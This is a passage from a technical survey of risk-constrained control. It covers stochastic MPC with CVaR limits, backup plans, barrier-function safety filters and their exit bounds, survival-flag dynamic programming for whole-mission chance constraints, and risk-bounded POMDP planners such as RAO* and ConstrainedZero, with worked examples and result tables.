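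The choice also matters when the model is wrong. Hewing and colleagues simulated a vehicle-like system whose speed had to stay within a limit at least 80% of the time, with actuators only a fifth as strong as the planner assumed. At the worst time step, the speed broke the limit in 19.8% of 1,000 runs with indirect feedback, compared with 11.0% with a controller that used the measured state in its constraints whenever possible. Adding a penalty to indirect feedback for predicted average speeds outside the tightened limit cut violations to 11.3%, and the control cost was still 20% lower than with the other controller. The penalty does not affect the original proof, so there is little reason to leave it out.

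### Limiting severity with the same method

*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) extends indirect feedback to limits on CVaR and entropic value-at-risk. It replaces the margin q_k with the chosen risk measure of the error after k steps. The proof needs only two properties of the measure: adding a fixed amount to a loss raises its risk by the same amount, and if one loss is always at least as large as another, its risk is at least as large too. If the limit is b and the error has risk r, the planner keeps the nominal state at or below b − r, so the risk of the true state is at most (b − r) + r = b.

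Value-at-risk has both properties, so ordinary chance constraints are a special case. Schießl and colleagues tested the method on a simulated voltage converter with ε = 40%, and every version met its limit in 15,000 sampled runs. At this ε, the Gaussian multiplier is 0.25 for value-at-risk, 0.97 for CVaR and 1.35 for entropic value-at-risk. Switching from value-at-risk to CVaR therefore nearly quadruples the margin, whereas at ε = 1% the switch increases it by only 15%.

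Their formulas for the Gaussian case mistakenly multiply κ by the variance instead of the standard deviation. For the vehicle with feedback, this would give a margin of 4 cm instead of 38 cm. The extension also keeps the limitation of indirect feedback, because the limit on severity applies on average from the start rather than from the vehicle's current position.

### Backup plans

A controller needs a rule for what to do when it cannot find a plan. Some designs guarantee only that such failures are unlikely. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems with Unbounded Additive Uncertainties* (2021), if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it has a solution at the next with a stated probability. If that probability were 99.9% and the steps were independent, a controller would have only a 37% chance of finding a plan at every one of 1,000 steps. The guarantee in *Data-driven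 Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) is stronger because the stated probability covers all later steps together, but it still leaves some chance of failure.

The safest backup is one the controller prepares before needing it. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020), Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues let a stochastic planner propose the next command, then look for a trajectory that would be safe afterwards against every movement the other vehicles could make. The backup overrides the proposed command if necessary. *Safe Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2022) uses a similar rule for general systems. The controller applies the stochastic command only if the backup problem will still have a solution at the next step. The emergency stops in Huang and colleagues' running budget serve the same purpose, but the planner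 counts their risk against the budget.

These methods guarantee safety only if the backup's worst-case bounds are correct. They also give up some of the efficiency that chance constraints were meant to provide, because a backup with wide bounds will often override the stochastic planner.

A solver can also run out of time even though a plan exists. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes three fallbacks for this case. The vehicle can use the latest safe trajectory from the unfinished calculation, continue with a still-valid part of the previous plan, or follow a separately planned stop inside the permitted driving area. A second controller can compute the stop in parallel. Continuing the previous plan is the quickest option, but that plan's original risk figure no longer applies if a gust has since moved the vehicle.

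### Relaxing the constraints

Another approach is to let the planner relax a constraint by an amount called a *slack variable*, which the cost function penalises. Fiacchini and colleagues use factors that enlarge the permitted regions for states and commands, and penalise the larger of the two enlargements. The planner always starts from the measured state, and the problem always has a solution because the regions can grow as much as necessary.

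In exchange, the planner gives up the original limit. In the opening example, the vehicle can aim for 0.2 m of clearance but needs 0.33 m, so the planner treats the wall as 0.13 m further away. It then guarantees with probability 99.95% that the vehicle will not go more than 0.13 m past the real wall, but the chance of hitting the wall is still 2.3%.

Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, with suitable margins, the expected enlargement does not increase from one step to the next. They also state that the expected enlargement factor converges to 1, meaning no enlargement. Taken literally, this cannot be right for unbounded disturbances, because the factor is never below 1 and sometimes has to be above it. Its average can come close to 1 but not converge to it.

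In one simulation, the system started on the boundary of its permitted region, where the standard problem had no solution. The results depended on how the planner treated the first command. The table shows averages over 1,000 ten-step runs. The safe region is an ellipse inside the actual limits.

| Limit on the first command | Average cost | Steps at which every run was outside the safe region |
|---|---|---|
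| None | 9,999 | None |
| Soft | 11,552 | 1 and 2 |
| Hard | 15,460 | 1 to 4 |

Without a limit, the controller returned to safety at once but exceeded the command limit in every run. A motor can exceed the command limit if it is set to prevent wear, but not if it is the most the motor can do.

Fiacchini and colleagues also compared their method with a controller that falls back on the predicted state when it can't find a plan from the measured one. From a starting point near the edge of the region where that controller has a solution, relaxing the constraints instead lowered the average cost by 23%. From a point well inside that region, the average costs were almost equal. They report no violation rates for this comparison, so some of the reduction may come from the looser constraints.

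### Minimising the risk first

In *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control*, Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues (2020) object that a slack variable for safety competes with the other objectives in the cost function. If the penalty is too low, the planner can trade safety for speed. A large enough penalty prevents this as long as the original constraints can be met, as in Hewing and colleagues' test. When they cannot be met, the planner again weighs the size of the violation against the other objectives.

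Brüdigam and colleagues put safety strictly first. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 m from a bicycle, which may end up as much as 0.5 m from its predicted position at the next step. A collision is then impossible if the car stays 1.5 m from the predicted position. The planner distinguishes three cases:

1. If every available command keeps this distance, choose the cheapest plan.
2. If no command does, choose the command with the lowest probability of a violation. When the bicycle's random movement is equally likely in all directions and small movements are likelier than large ones, this is the command that takes the car furthest from the predicted position.
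3. If only some commands keep the distance, choose the cheapest plan that begins with one of them.

One of the cases always applies, so the planner always has a command to send, even if the bicycle suddenly becomes less predictable. The method also avoids a weakness of chance constraints. Under such a constraint, a planner with a 1% limit may pass the bicycle at a 1% risk even when keeping slightly more distance would remove the risk with almost no downside.

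The drawback is that the risk no longer has a fixed upper limit, because in the second case the planner accepts the lowest risk it can find, however high. It also minimises the risk only at the next step, so it may steer somewhere that makes the following step more dangerous. Minimising it over more steps makes the planner almost as cautious as a worst-case one. Brüdigam and colleagues add that the vehicle may oscillate, retreating from the bicycle in the second case and approaching it again in the first.

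The method also requires the random movement to be bounded. With a Gaussian distribution, every command has some risk, so the second case would always apply and the car would move as far away as it could without regard to its destination. The designer therefore has to cut the distribution off, and the cutoff determines how much risk the planner ignores, much as ε would. The planner could instead keep the ordinary chance constraint and minimise the risk only when no plan satisfies it. In the opening example, the vehicle would then move the full 0.1 m away from the wall, leaving the 2.3% risk.

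## Bounding long-run risk with a rule checked at each step

A planner that plans over a horizon must solve a new problem at every step, and that problem may have no solution or take too long to solve. A *safety filter* only checks whether an action proposed by another controller, often a neural network, meets a condition on the next step. If it does, the vehicle carries out the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that meets the condition. It is difficult to find a one-step condition that limits the risk of the whole mission.

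### The exit bound

A *barrier function* B assigns a non-negative number to every state. It is small where the mission starts and at least λ at every unsafe state, where λ is usually 1. Without disturbances, a filter could simply forbid any action that raises B. With unbounded disturbances, no action can rule out a rise, so the filter limits the average rise instead:

E[B(x_(k+1)) | x_k] ≤ B(x_k) + c.

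Here x_k is the state at step k, E averages over the next disturbance, and c is the average rise allowed per step. If every action meets this condition, then

P(any violation within T steps) ≤ (B(x_0) + cT) / λ.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2018), in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use this bound to check systems against requirements such as "never enter region A after region B". The proof has four steps:

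1. Let W_k = B(x_k) + c(T − k), the current barrier value plus all the average rise still allowed. It is never negative.
2. From one step to the next, B rises by at most c on average and the second term falls by exactly c. The expected next value of W is therefore at most its current value, which makes W a *supermartingale*.
3. By *Ville's inequality*, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at W_0 reaches λ with probability at most W_0/λ. To see why, stop the process when it first reaches λ. Its average at the end is still at most W_0, so Markov's inequality gives the result.
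4. W_k is never below B(x_k), so any run that reaches an unsafe state also brings W to λ. Substituting W_0 = B(x_0) + cT gives the bound.

With B(x_0) = 0.001, c = 0.00001, λ = 1 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 1.1%. Almost all of it comes from the allowed rise, so the same filter's bound grows to 10.1% over 10,000 steps and is no longer useful over 100,000. To meet a mission limit Δ, the designer needs c ≤ (λΔ − B(x_0))/T. For a 1% limit in this example, c can be at most 0.000009.

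The bound holds even if violations at different steps are dependent. Like any mission limit, though, it covers only the risk as assessed at the start.

### Finding a barrier function

The bound depends heavily on the choice of B. Suppose a vehicle drives midway between two walls, each 0.6 m from its path. At each step, feedback halves the vehicle's deviation d from the path, and noise adds a Gaussian displacement with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. One obvious barrier is B = (d/0.6)², which equals 1 at either wall. After one step the average of d² is d²/4 + 0.01, so c = 0.01/0.36 ≈ 0.028, and the bound reaches 100% after 36 steps.

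A steeper barrier gives a much tighter bound. The function B = exp(30(d² − 0.36)) also equals 1 at the walls but is only 0.00002 on the centre line. Its average rise per step is largest there, at 0.000012, so the bound for 1,000 steps is 1.2%. This bound still overstates the risk about sixtyfold, because the violation probabilities of the 1,000 steps add up to 0.02%.

With many state variables, nobody can find such a function by hand. A common approach, used in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019), is to search among polynomials. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, object that the usual search method, sum-of-squares programming, scales poorly with the number of state variables.

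The ideal barrier B is the probability of a violation in the remaining steps. Its average doesn't change from one step to the next, so c = 0 and the bound is exact. Computing this probability requires dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of the mission over all states. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) describes barrier functions as a way to bound the probability with less computation.

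Cosner and colleagues try to tighten the bound by changing the condition. They use a function h that is positive in safe states and never exceeds M, and require its expected next value to be at least αh, with α slightly below 1. The risk over K steps is then at most

1 − (h(x_0)/M) · α^K.

They call bounds that grow linearly with time weak, but at the risk levels a designer would accept, such a bound is nearly as tight as their own formula. With α = 0.99999 and a start at h = M, their formula bounds the risk over 1,000 steps at 0.995%, and the linear bound with c = 1 − α gives 1%. Over 100,000 steps the bounds are 63% and 100%, both too high to be useful.

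*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) also notes that risk bounds based on Ville's inequality approach 100% over time, and proposes using Freedman's inequality instead, which accounts for how much the barrier value can vary. No inequality can entirely prevent the risk from growing over time if the safe region is bounded and the disturbances are unbounded. A guarantee with no time limit needs c = 0, and Jagtap and colleagues point out that this assumes the noise vanishes at the system's resting point.

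### Curved barriers and noisy measurements

Computing the average of h over all disturbances can be slow, so many filters evaluate h only at the average next state. This can make an action look safer than it is. On a path 1 m wide, take h = 0.25 − y², where y is the distance from the centre line in metres. The average of h is lower than h at the average position by exactly the variance of y. By *Jensen's inequality*, the average is never higher for any function that curves downwards. To correct for this gap, Cosner and colleagues subtract half the largest curvature of h times the total variance of the disturbance from h at the average next state.

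The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot walking along a 7 m path. In 50 runs per controller, the robot left the path least often, and by the smallest distances, when it used this method. But the test used α = 0.99, at which the theorem's bound on the risk of failure passes 50% after 69 time steps. The walk takes 35 seconds at the commanded speed. If the filter acted about twice a second or more, the bound passed 50% before the walk ended, so the evidence for safety comes from the simulation rather than the theorem.

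In *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026) extend the method to a system that cannot measure its state exactly. They use a Kalman filter to estimate the state from a motion model and noisy measurements. They then choose a distance so that the probability that the estimation error ever exceeds it during the mission is at most s, and shrink the safe set to allow for an error of that size. The mission risk is then at most s plus the exit bound for the estimated state.

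They compared the filter with one based on worst-case CVaR, tuning both to the same measured safety at levels from 40% to 99%, with 100 runs at each level. These levels came from tuning and were not limits the designer set in advance. Even the 99% level, one failure in 100 runs, is consistent with a true risk of about 5%. For an elliptical safe set, the new filter took 45 to 60 milliseconds per decision, while the other took 2.7 to 5.0 seconds. For a safe set with one straight boundary, the new filter was slower, taking 11 to 15 milliseconds compared with 7 to 10.

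The theory also does not cover the straight boundary. The boundary has no curvature, so the Jensen correction is zero, and h lacks the upper limit that the exit bound requires. That test was safe because of an extra margin that Zhao and colleagues tuned. In a separate test with a pendulum, measured safety was consistently above the theoretical bound, but they set s to 5%, so the theory could not have guaranteed a mission risk below 5%.

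### Filters with a separate limit at each step

Other filters put a chance constraint only on each step, so the designer has to compound the step risks to get a guarantee for the whole mission. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this explicitly. If the one-step condition fails with probability at most δ from every safe state, the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^H. The steps need not be independent, because the bound on each step's failure probability holds given the current state.

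The requirement that the limit hold "from every safe state" is demanding. For the vehicle beside the wall, a 1% limit over 1,000 steps requires the 0.43 m margin calculated earlier, and a vehicle already 0.1 m from the wall may be unable to reach that margin in one step. The exit bound is more lenient here. B is already high near the wall, so the filter can accept a high risk there without breaking the condition.

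Sharma and Sivaranjani make only the per-step claim for their sampled filter. *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker per-step claim, which holds only on average over time. Its method predicts an interval for the amount by which the next state will satisfy the barrier condition, and accepts an action only if the lower end is at least zero. Zhou and colleagues learn separate upper and lower ends that vary with the state, whereas most conformal intervals extend equally far on both sides of the prediction. The method then adjusts the risk level by adaptive conformal inference. An outcome outside the interval is not necessarily a collision, since it may be better than predicted.

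Zhou and colleagues simulated a robot passing a round obstacle of radius 1, with 100 runs for each of three kinds of noise. A filter that ignored the noise failed in every run, while the conformal filters, one using the new intervals and one using symmetric intervals, always succeeded. The smallest clearance was 0.003 to 0.006 with the new intervals and 0.013 to 0.016 with the symmetric ones. Zhou and colleagues present the closer approach as an improvement because the robot takes a less cautious path. However, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 per step, several times the smallest clearance with the new intervals, and 100 runs without a collision cannot rule out a mission risk of 3%.

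### When no action is allowed

A filter can only choose among actions that the motors can deliver, and sometimes none of them meets the condition. The main theorem of Sharma and Sivaranjani is therefore that either the problem has no solution or its solution meets the risk limit with the stated confidence. Their second theorem states that a solution always exists if, for every disturbance, some command keeps h from falling. As written, this assumption is too weak in general, because a single command has to work for all the sampled disturbances. For example, a vehicle midway between two walls needs opposite commands for a gust to the left and a gust to the right.

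*Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that limits the CVaR of h at the next step and relaxes the risk level when necessary. The filter tries risk levels from strict to loose, up to a cap, and uses the first one that allows at least one action. It also widens the safety zone around an obstacle that is approaching the robot, so the robot turns earlier and has more room to relax the limit later.

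They simulated a robot among five moving obstacles that made no attempt to avoid it:

| Risk level | Safety zone | Reached the goal | Collided | Always had an allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Widening | 91.7% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85.9% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Fixed at 1% | Widening | 68.1% | 0.7% | 68.9% |
| Fixed at 1% | Fixed | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Fixed at 99% | Fixed | 57.5% | 10.8% | 68.3% |

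The fixed 1% level may be less safe than it looks, because every run in those rows is either a success, a collision or a run in which the filter found no allowed action. A real robot in the last group would still have to do something, and might collide. The adaptive filter avoids that problem but has a weak formal guarantee. Its cap was 50%, and a CVaR limit at that level still permits a 50% chance of collision at the next step. Ten such steps in a row could leave only a 0.1% chance of avoiding a collision. Unlike the running budget of Huang and colleagues, the filter also does not track the risk it has already taken, so it can use a loose level repeatedly. Wang, Kim and colleagues add that there may be no allowed action even at the cap.

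### Conditions built from long-term safety

A state can be safe now and still lead to an unavoidable violation. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing, Nakahira and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated system that is safe as long as its position x is at least 1. Below 1.5, the controls stop working and the system drifts downwards. A filter that considers only the distance to 1 lets the system reach 1.5, when it is too late to prevent a violation.

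Their solution is to apply the one-step condition to a long-term probability. Let F(x) be the probability of staying safe for the next H seconds from state x. The filter accepts an action only if

expected rate of change of F ≥ −a · (F − (1 − ε)),

where a is a positive constant. When F is well above the target 1 − ε, the action may lower it. At the target, F may not fall on average, and below the target it must rise. Taking averages on both sides gives the same inequality for the average of F over all runs. If that average starts above the target, it can therefore never cross it. For many vehicle models the condition is linear in the action, so the filter can check it quickly.

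In a first test without the trap, the average of F stayed close to the 90% target with the new filter but fell with three filters that used short-sighted conditions. One of those three used a chance constraint with the same ε of 10%, but the comparison is uneven because its 10% was the risk allowed at each instant, while the new filter's 10% was the risk over ten seconds.

In the trap, F averaged about 80% with the new filter and zero with the others, but the target was 90%. The proof assumes that some action always meets the condition, and inside the trap none does. The starting point may also have been too risky. With the test's upward drift and noise and no control, a system that starts at x = 3 falls to 1.5 with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%, which is close to the 20% gap between the observed average and 100%.

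The guarantee also depends on the length of time F covers. With a fixed ten-second window, the filter can allow a 10% risk in every window, so the risk over a long mission can be much higher. Wang, Jing and colleagues also describe a version in which the window shrinks as the mission proceeds, so that it always covers the remaining time. Both versions require estimates of F. The researchers used 10,000 simulated trajectories for each estimate, and suggest computing the estimates before the mission so that the filter only has to look them up.

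## Computing policies under a whole-mission risk limit

*Dynamic programming* can compute the long-term safety probabilities that such a filter needs, and it can choose the actions too. Working backwards in time, it picks the action for each state that minimizes the immediate cost plus the average later cost, and stores that total for use one step earlier. This produces a policy that covers every state the vehicle might reach. But ordinary dynamic programming cannot enforce a limit on the probability of any violation during the mission, because the best action may depend on whether a violation has already happened.

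Suppose a delivery robot has to pass through two doorways. Driving slowly takes 2 minutes per doorway and never scrapes the frame. Driving fast takes 1 minute and has a 10% chance of a scrape, which doesn't delay the robot. At most 5% of missions may include a scrape. The limit gives the robot a reason to slow down at the second doorway only if it passed the first cleanly, because after a scrape the mission has already failed. A policy based only on position and time has to treat the two cases alike.

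In *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, Wang and Gros (2022) explain that dynamic programming can handle a penalty on mission risk if the penalty on an average risk equals the average of the penalties, as it does when the penalty is proportional to the risk. A hard limit doesn't meet this condition because it acts as a penalty that is zero up to Δ and infinite above it. They make dynamic programming usable again by adding a function to the state, but this makes the problem much harder to compute.

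### Recording survival and pricing risk

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, show that one extra bit is enough. Their method has five steps:

1. Add a *survival flag* to the state. It starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there.
2. Choose a price λ and charge it once, when the flag drops. The planner then minimises expected cost + λ · P(any violation).
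3. Solve this problem backwards. The price is proportional to the risk, so ordinary dynamic programming works.
4. Raise λ if the resulting policy is too risky and lower it if the policy is safer than necessary. A higher price never gives a riskier policy, so the planner can search by repeatedly halving an interval.
5. If no single policy uses exactly the allowed risk, choose at random between the two policies on either side of the limit before the mission starts.

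With λ = 10.5 minutes, the robot chooses the speed with the lowest expected time plus penalty. At the second doorway, a robot with flag 0 drives fast, for a total of 1 minute. With flag 1, the total is 2 for driving slowly and 1 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 2.05 for driving fast, so it drives slowly. At the first doorway, the total is 2 + 2 = 4 for driving slowly and 1 + 0.1 × (10.5 + 1) + 0.9 × 2 = 3.95 for driving fast, so the robot drives fast. Repeating the calculation with other values of λ gives three policies.

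| Price λ | Policy | Average time | Risk of any scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 11 | Slow at both doorways | 4 min | 0% |
| 10 to 11 | Fast at the first, then slow unless it has already scraped a frame | 2.9 min | 10% |
| Below 10 | Fast at both doorways | 2 min | 19% |

No value of λ gives a single policy with a risk of 5%. The best single policy within the limit is to drive slowly throughout, which takes 4 minutes. But at λ = 11 the first two policies tie, and a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between them before setting off has a 5% risk and an average time of 3.45 minutes.

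The planner never needs more than two policies. Each policy has one risk and one cost, so it is a point in a plane, and a random choice between two policies lies on the line joining their points. The cheapest mixtures lie on the lower edge of the resulting shape, which consists of such lines and single points. If S = 1 − Δ is the required safety, the planner should choose the safer policy with probability

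(S − safety of the riskier policy) / (safety of the safer policy − safety of the riskier policy).

For the robot this is (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

The planner first computes the lowest-cost policy and the safest one. If the lowest-cost policy meets the risk limit, the planner can stop. If the safest policy exceeds the limit, no policy can meet it. Otherwise, λ lies between zero and the cost difference between the two policies divided by the margin by which the safest policy's risk is below the limit. For the robot, the upper end is 2/0.05 = 40, and the search tries 20, 10, 15, 12.5 and so on, converging to 11. After ten halvings, the cost of the mixture is within 0.01 minutes of the optimum.

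Randomising is awkward to defend to a regulator because half of the robot's missions run at a 10% risk, and the 5% figure holds only before the coin toss. An operator who wants every mission to stay within the limit has to use the best single policy and accept the higher cost.

### The comparison with the union bound

An earlier method, published by Ono, Pavone, Kuwata and Balaram in 2015, avoids the survival flag by applying the union bound to the mission limit. The planner then adds a penalty of λ for every step spent in an unsafe state, so ordinary dynamic programming works without any record of the past. In *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024) report that Ono and colleagues used the method for entry, descent and landing on Mars and for planning drives on the surface.

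The union bound overcounts long violations, as it does when a planner divides risk among steps, and here it can also rank policies wrongly. Schmid and colleagues give an example of two policies with equal objective values before the risk penalty. The first has a 10% chance of entering the unsafe region at the start and staying there for three steps, while the second has a 20% chance of entering it at the last step. The union bound gives them penalties of 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so it prefers the second policy for any positive λ, even though that policy is twice as likely to fail.

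They compared the two methods on a simulated vehicle that steers towards a point at constant speed, and on a fishery whose stock should stay above a critical level for 100 steps. Lower costs and larger catches are better.

| Test | Required safety | Union bound | Survival flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, first layout: cost | 90% | 7,580 | 7,260 |
| Vehicle, second layout: cost | 60% | 5,822 | 4,122 |
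| Vehicle, second layout: cost | 10% | 4,113 | 1,522 |
| Fishery: catch | 75% | 121.69 | 130.13 |

In the first and last rows, Schmid and colleagues adjusted λ until both policies had the same true safety. The survival flag then lowered the vehicle's cost by 4% and raised the catch by 7%. In the second layout, the union-bound planner used its own overestimate of the risk, so its policy was safer than required, which biases the comparison in the flag's favour. With an exact risk calculation in the 10% case, the union-bound planner's cost drops from 4,113 to 3,330.

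These limits are much looser than most designers would accept. The two methods' costs came closer together as the required safety rose, so the gap at 10% safety is a poor guide to the gap for a mission with Δ = 1%. The union bound's main drawback in the fishery was that, by its estimate, no policy could reach 75% safety.

### An exact answer from two linear programs

Halving the price interval only approaches the best policy. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, find it exactly when the numbers of states and actions are finite. A *linear program* minimises or maximises a linear function under linear constraints. Theirs treats λ and the stored cost of every state as unknowns, and requires that

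stored cost of a state ≤ cost of an action + average stored cost one step later

for every state and every action. At the last step, the stored cost may be at most the final cost minus λΔ if the run succeeded, and at most the final cost plus λ(1 − Δ) if it failed. Maximising the stored cost of the starting state gives the right λ.

The objective includes only the starting state's cost, so the stored costs of other states can still be too low. A second linear program corrects them by fixing λ and maximising a weighted sum of the costs of all states. The planner then uses the corrected costs to find the lowest-cost and the safest of the tied policies, and mixes the two.

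The method also covers missions that must reach a target. The flag then has three values: failed, still safe, and arrived. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target with probability 60%. One of the tied policies succeeded 51.72% of the time at a cost of 10.45, and the other succeeded 64.04% of the time at a cost of 13.57. The best mixture of the two reached exactly 60% at a cost of 12.55. In another test, the vehicle had to stay safe with probability 90%, and a single policy met the limit exactly without mixing. Its cost was 3.63, while the safest policy stayed safe 94.7% of the time at a cost of 11.87.

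"Exact" refers to the model, however, in which Schmid and colleagues replaced the continuous position with an 11-by-11 grid. When they ran the 90% policy on the original continuous system, it was safe in only 86.35% of 10,000 runs, so it violated the constraint over a third more often than allowed. A designer should test the policy on the continuous system and, if the policy is not safe often enough, tighten Δ or refine the grid.

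### Violating a constraint on purpose

In the first vehicle test, the vehicle following the union-bound policy left the forbidden area as quickly as it could after entering it. Under the optimal policy, it continued through the area, because the penalty λ applies only to the first violation. Part of the optimal policy's cost advantage therefore comes from ignoring the constraint after that violation.

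A policy computed this way can violate the constraint deliberately. The multiplier λ sets how much extra time the policy will accept to avoid a violation. If λ is 11 minutes and the only safe route takes 12 minutes longer, the delivery robot will scrape the door frame on purpose. The mission limit still holds as long as such situations are rare, much as in the lottery example of time inconsistency. Schmid and colleagues call such policies controversial for many applications. They consider the formulation suitable when the mission restarts many times and the constraint no longer matters after a violation, which is truer of a test rig than of a warehouse with people in it.

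Penalizing every unsafe step does not solve the problem. In the fishery, the union-bound policy protected the stock until near the end, when few steps remained to be penalized, and then fished it to collapse to increase the catch. The policy with the survival flag fished more heavily early and took whatever was left once a collapse looked likely.

Schmid and colleagues leave other definitions of safety to future work, but a designer can already restrict the policy in several ways:

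- Prescribe what happens after a violation. If the robot must drive slowly after a scrape, the policy that starts fast takes 3 minutes instead of 2.9, and the mixture takes 3.5 instead of 3.45. The rule costs three seconds on average.
- Include the harm of later violations in the cost. This works if the designer can put a sensible figure on that harm.
- Cap the risk of each action. With a 5% cap, the robot may never drive fast through a doorway, and the mission takes 4 minutes. The cap prevents deliberate scrapes whenever a safer action exists, but the robot could still enter a situation where no safe action is left.

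Capping the remaining risk from each state closes that last gap, provided some policy can meet the cap in every state the robot might reach.

### From all states to a search tree

Dynamic programming and the linear programs both have to cover the entire state space. With 50 grid cells per variable, two variables give 2,500 states and six give about 16 billion. A search tree avoids this by starting from the current state and adding only the actions and outcomes that might follow.

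Lamarre and colleagues use such a tree for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole. The rover's state consists of its position, the time, its battery charge and the next place to visit. Random faults stop the rover for a while, which may be harmless in sunlight but can drain the battery in permanent shadow. If faults occur once every 5 km on average, a 1 km drive has an 18% chance of at least one. The planner does ordinary route planning in advance. During the mission, it analyses the chance of getting back to safety, and the rover uses the tree to decide when to turn back after a fault.

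For larger problems, *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) builds the search tree by random simulation. Earlier methods needed strong problem-specific estimates or were limited to a few million states, because the best action depends on the failure probability of the whole policy that follows.

### When the vehicle cannot see its state

So far we have assumed that the planner observes the state exactly. If it has only noisy observations, it plans with a *belief*, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given all past actions and observations. The resulting problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The survival flag may also be hidden, since a robot may not detect that it has scraped a door.

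The *execution risk* of a policy is the probability of at least one failure from now until the end of the mission, given the current belief. If p is the chance of failure now, then

execution risk = p + (1 − p) · (risk of the rest, given no failure now).

The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a rover has to drive twice across a plain that has a 10% chance of having a weak crust, and each drive on a weak crust has a 50% chance of breaking through. The first drive has a 5% risk. Surviving it lowers the probability of a weak crust to 5.3%, so the second drive has a 2.6% risk and the total risk is 7.5%. Ignoring this evidence would give a total of 9.75%.

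Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) derive execution risk for POMDPs and use it to prune a search tree. Their algorithm, RAO\*, expands the most promising branches first. For unexplored branches, it uses an *admissible* risk estimate, which is never higher than the true risk, so it can safely discard any branch whose estimate exceeds the limit. The resulting policy is optimal among deterministic policies with a fixed horizon. Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO\* on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science missions. *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles* introduces Iterative RAO\*, which applies the idea to a car among other vehicles and looks up manoeuvres computed in advance.

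An optimistic risk estimate is safe to use for pruning but not for stopping the search early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. The search stops before exploring one dangerous branch, so it counts that branch's risk as zero and reports a total risk of 1/4 for its chosen policy. The true risk is at least 3/4. The paper's own planner uses linear programming over the explored part of the tree to choose action probabilities, so it can randomise.

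Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, add that an action that survives RAO* pruning may still violate the limit, so the planner must check it again. They also object that a chance constraint averages over future observations and can hide a few very dangerous beliefs. They instead propose a constraint with two limits. Every belief along the way must give at least a stated probability of being safe, and this must hold with a second stated probability over future observations. Their pruning test is exact for this constraint, so it needs no second check.

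### A learned estimate of failure

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-made risk estimate with a neural network. It builds on BetaZero, a planner that adapts the game-playing method AlphaZero to beliefs. The network takes the mean and spread of the belief and predicts which actions look promising, the expected reward, and the probability of failure from that point on.

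In each training round, the planner runs many simulated missions and labels each step by whether a failure occurred at that step or later. It then retrains the network on those labels, the rewards, and the actions that the search preferred. Summarizing the vehicle's possible positions by their mean and spread can hide where it is likely to be. For example, two equally likely positions 20 m apart can have the same mean and spread as a single broad cloud around the midpoint, even though the vehicle is almost certainly not there.

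During a mission, the planner searches a tree of beliefs before each action:

1. It picks an action whose estimated risk is within the current threshold, favouring high rewards and actions it has rarely tried.
2. It simulates the action and an observation, and updates the belief.
3. When it reaches a new belief, it asks the network for the future failure probability p′ instead of simulating the rest of the mission.
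4. It combines this with the immediate risk p as p + δ(1 − p)p′, where δ is a discount, and averages the result over all visits to the action.
5. It adjusts the threshold for that belief.

The formula in step 4 treats immediate and future failure as independent. For the rover on the plain, with δ = 1 and no observation of the crust, it overestimates the risk, giving 9.75% instead of 7.5%. A δ below 1 lowers the estimate because it gives later failures less weight.

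The threshold starts at the user's limit Δ. It rises by η(1 − Δ) if the latest action's estimated risk is above the threshold and falls by ηΔ otherwise, where η is a small step size. This is a modified form of the adaptive conformal update. The planner then clips the threshold to the range between the lowest and highest estimated risks of the actions tried, so at least one action always qualifies.

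Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks. In the localisation task, an agent on a line must stop near the origin but can see its position clearly only when it is some distance from there. In the aircraft task, it must avoid a near collision while giving few alerts. In the CO2 task, it decides where to drill and how fast to inject the gas, and any leak counts as a failure. Each entry gives the failure rate over 100 runs, followed by the average reward.

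| | Localisation, limit 1% | Aircraft, limit 1% | CO2 storage, limit 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%, 13.07 | 0%, −0.74 | 5%, 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%, 27.47 | 3%, −1.00 | 69%, 6.18 |
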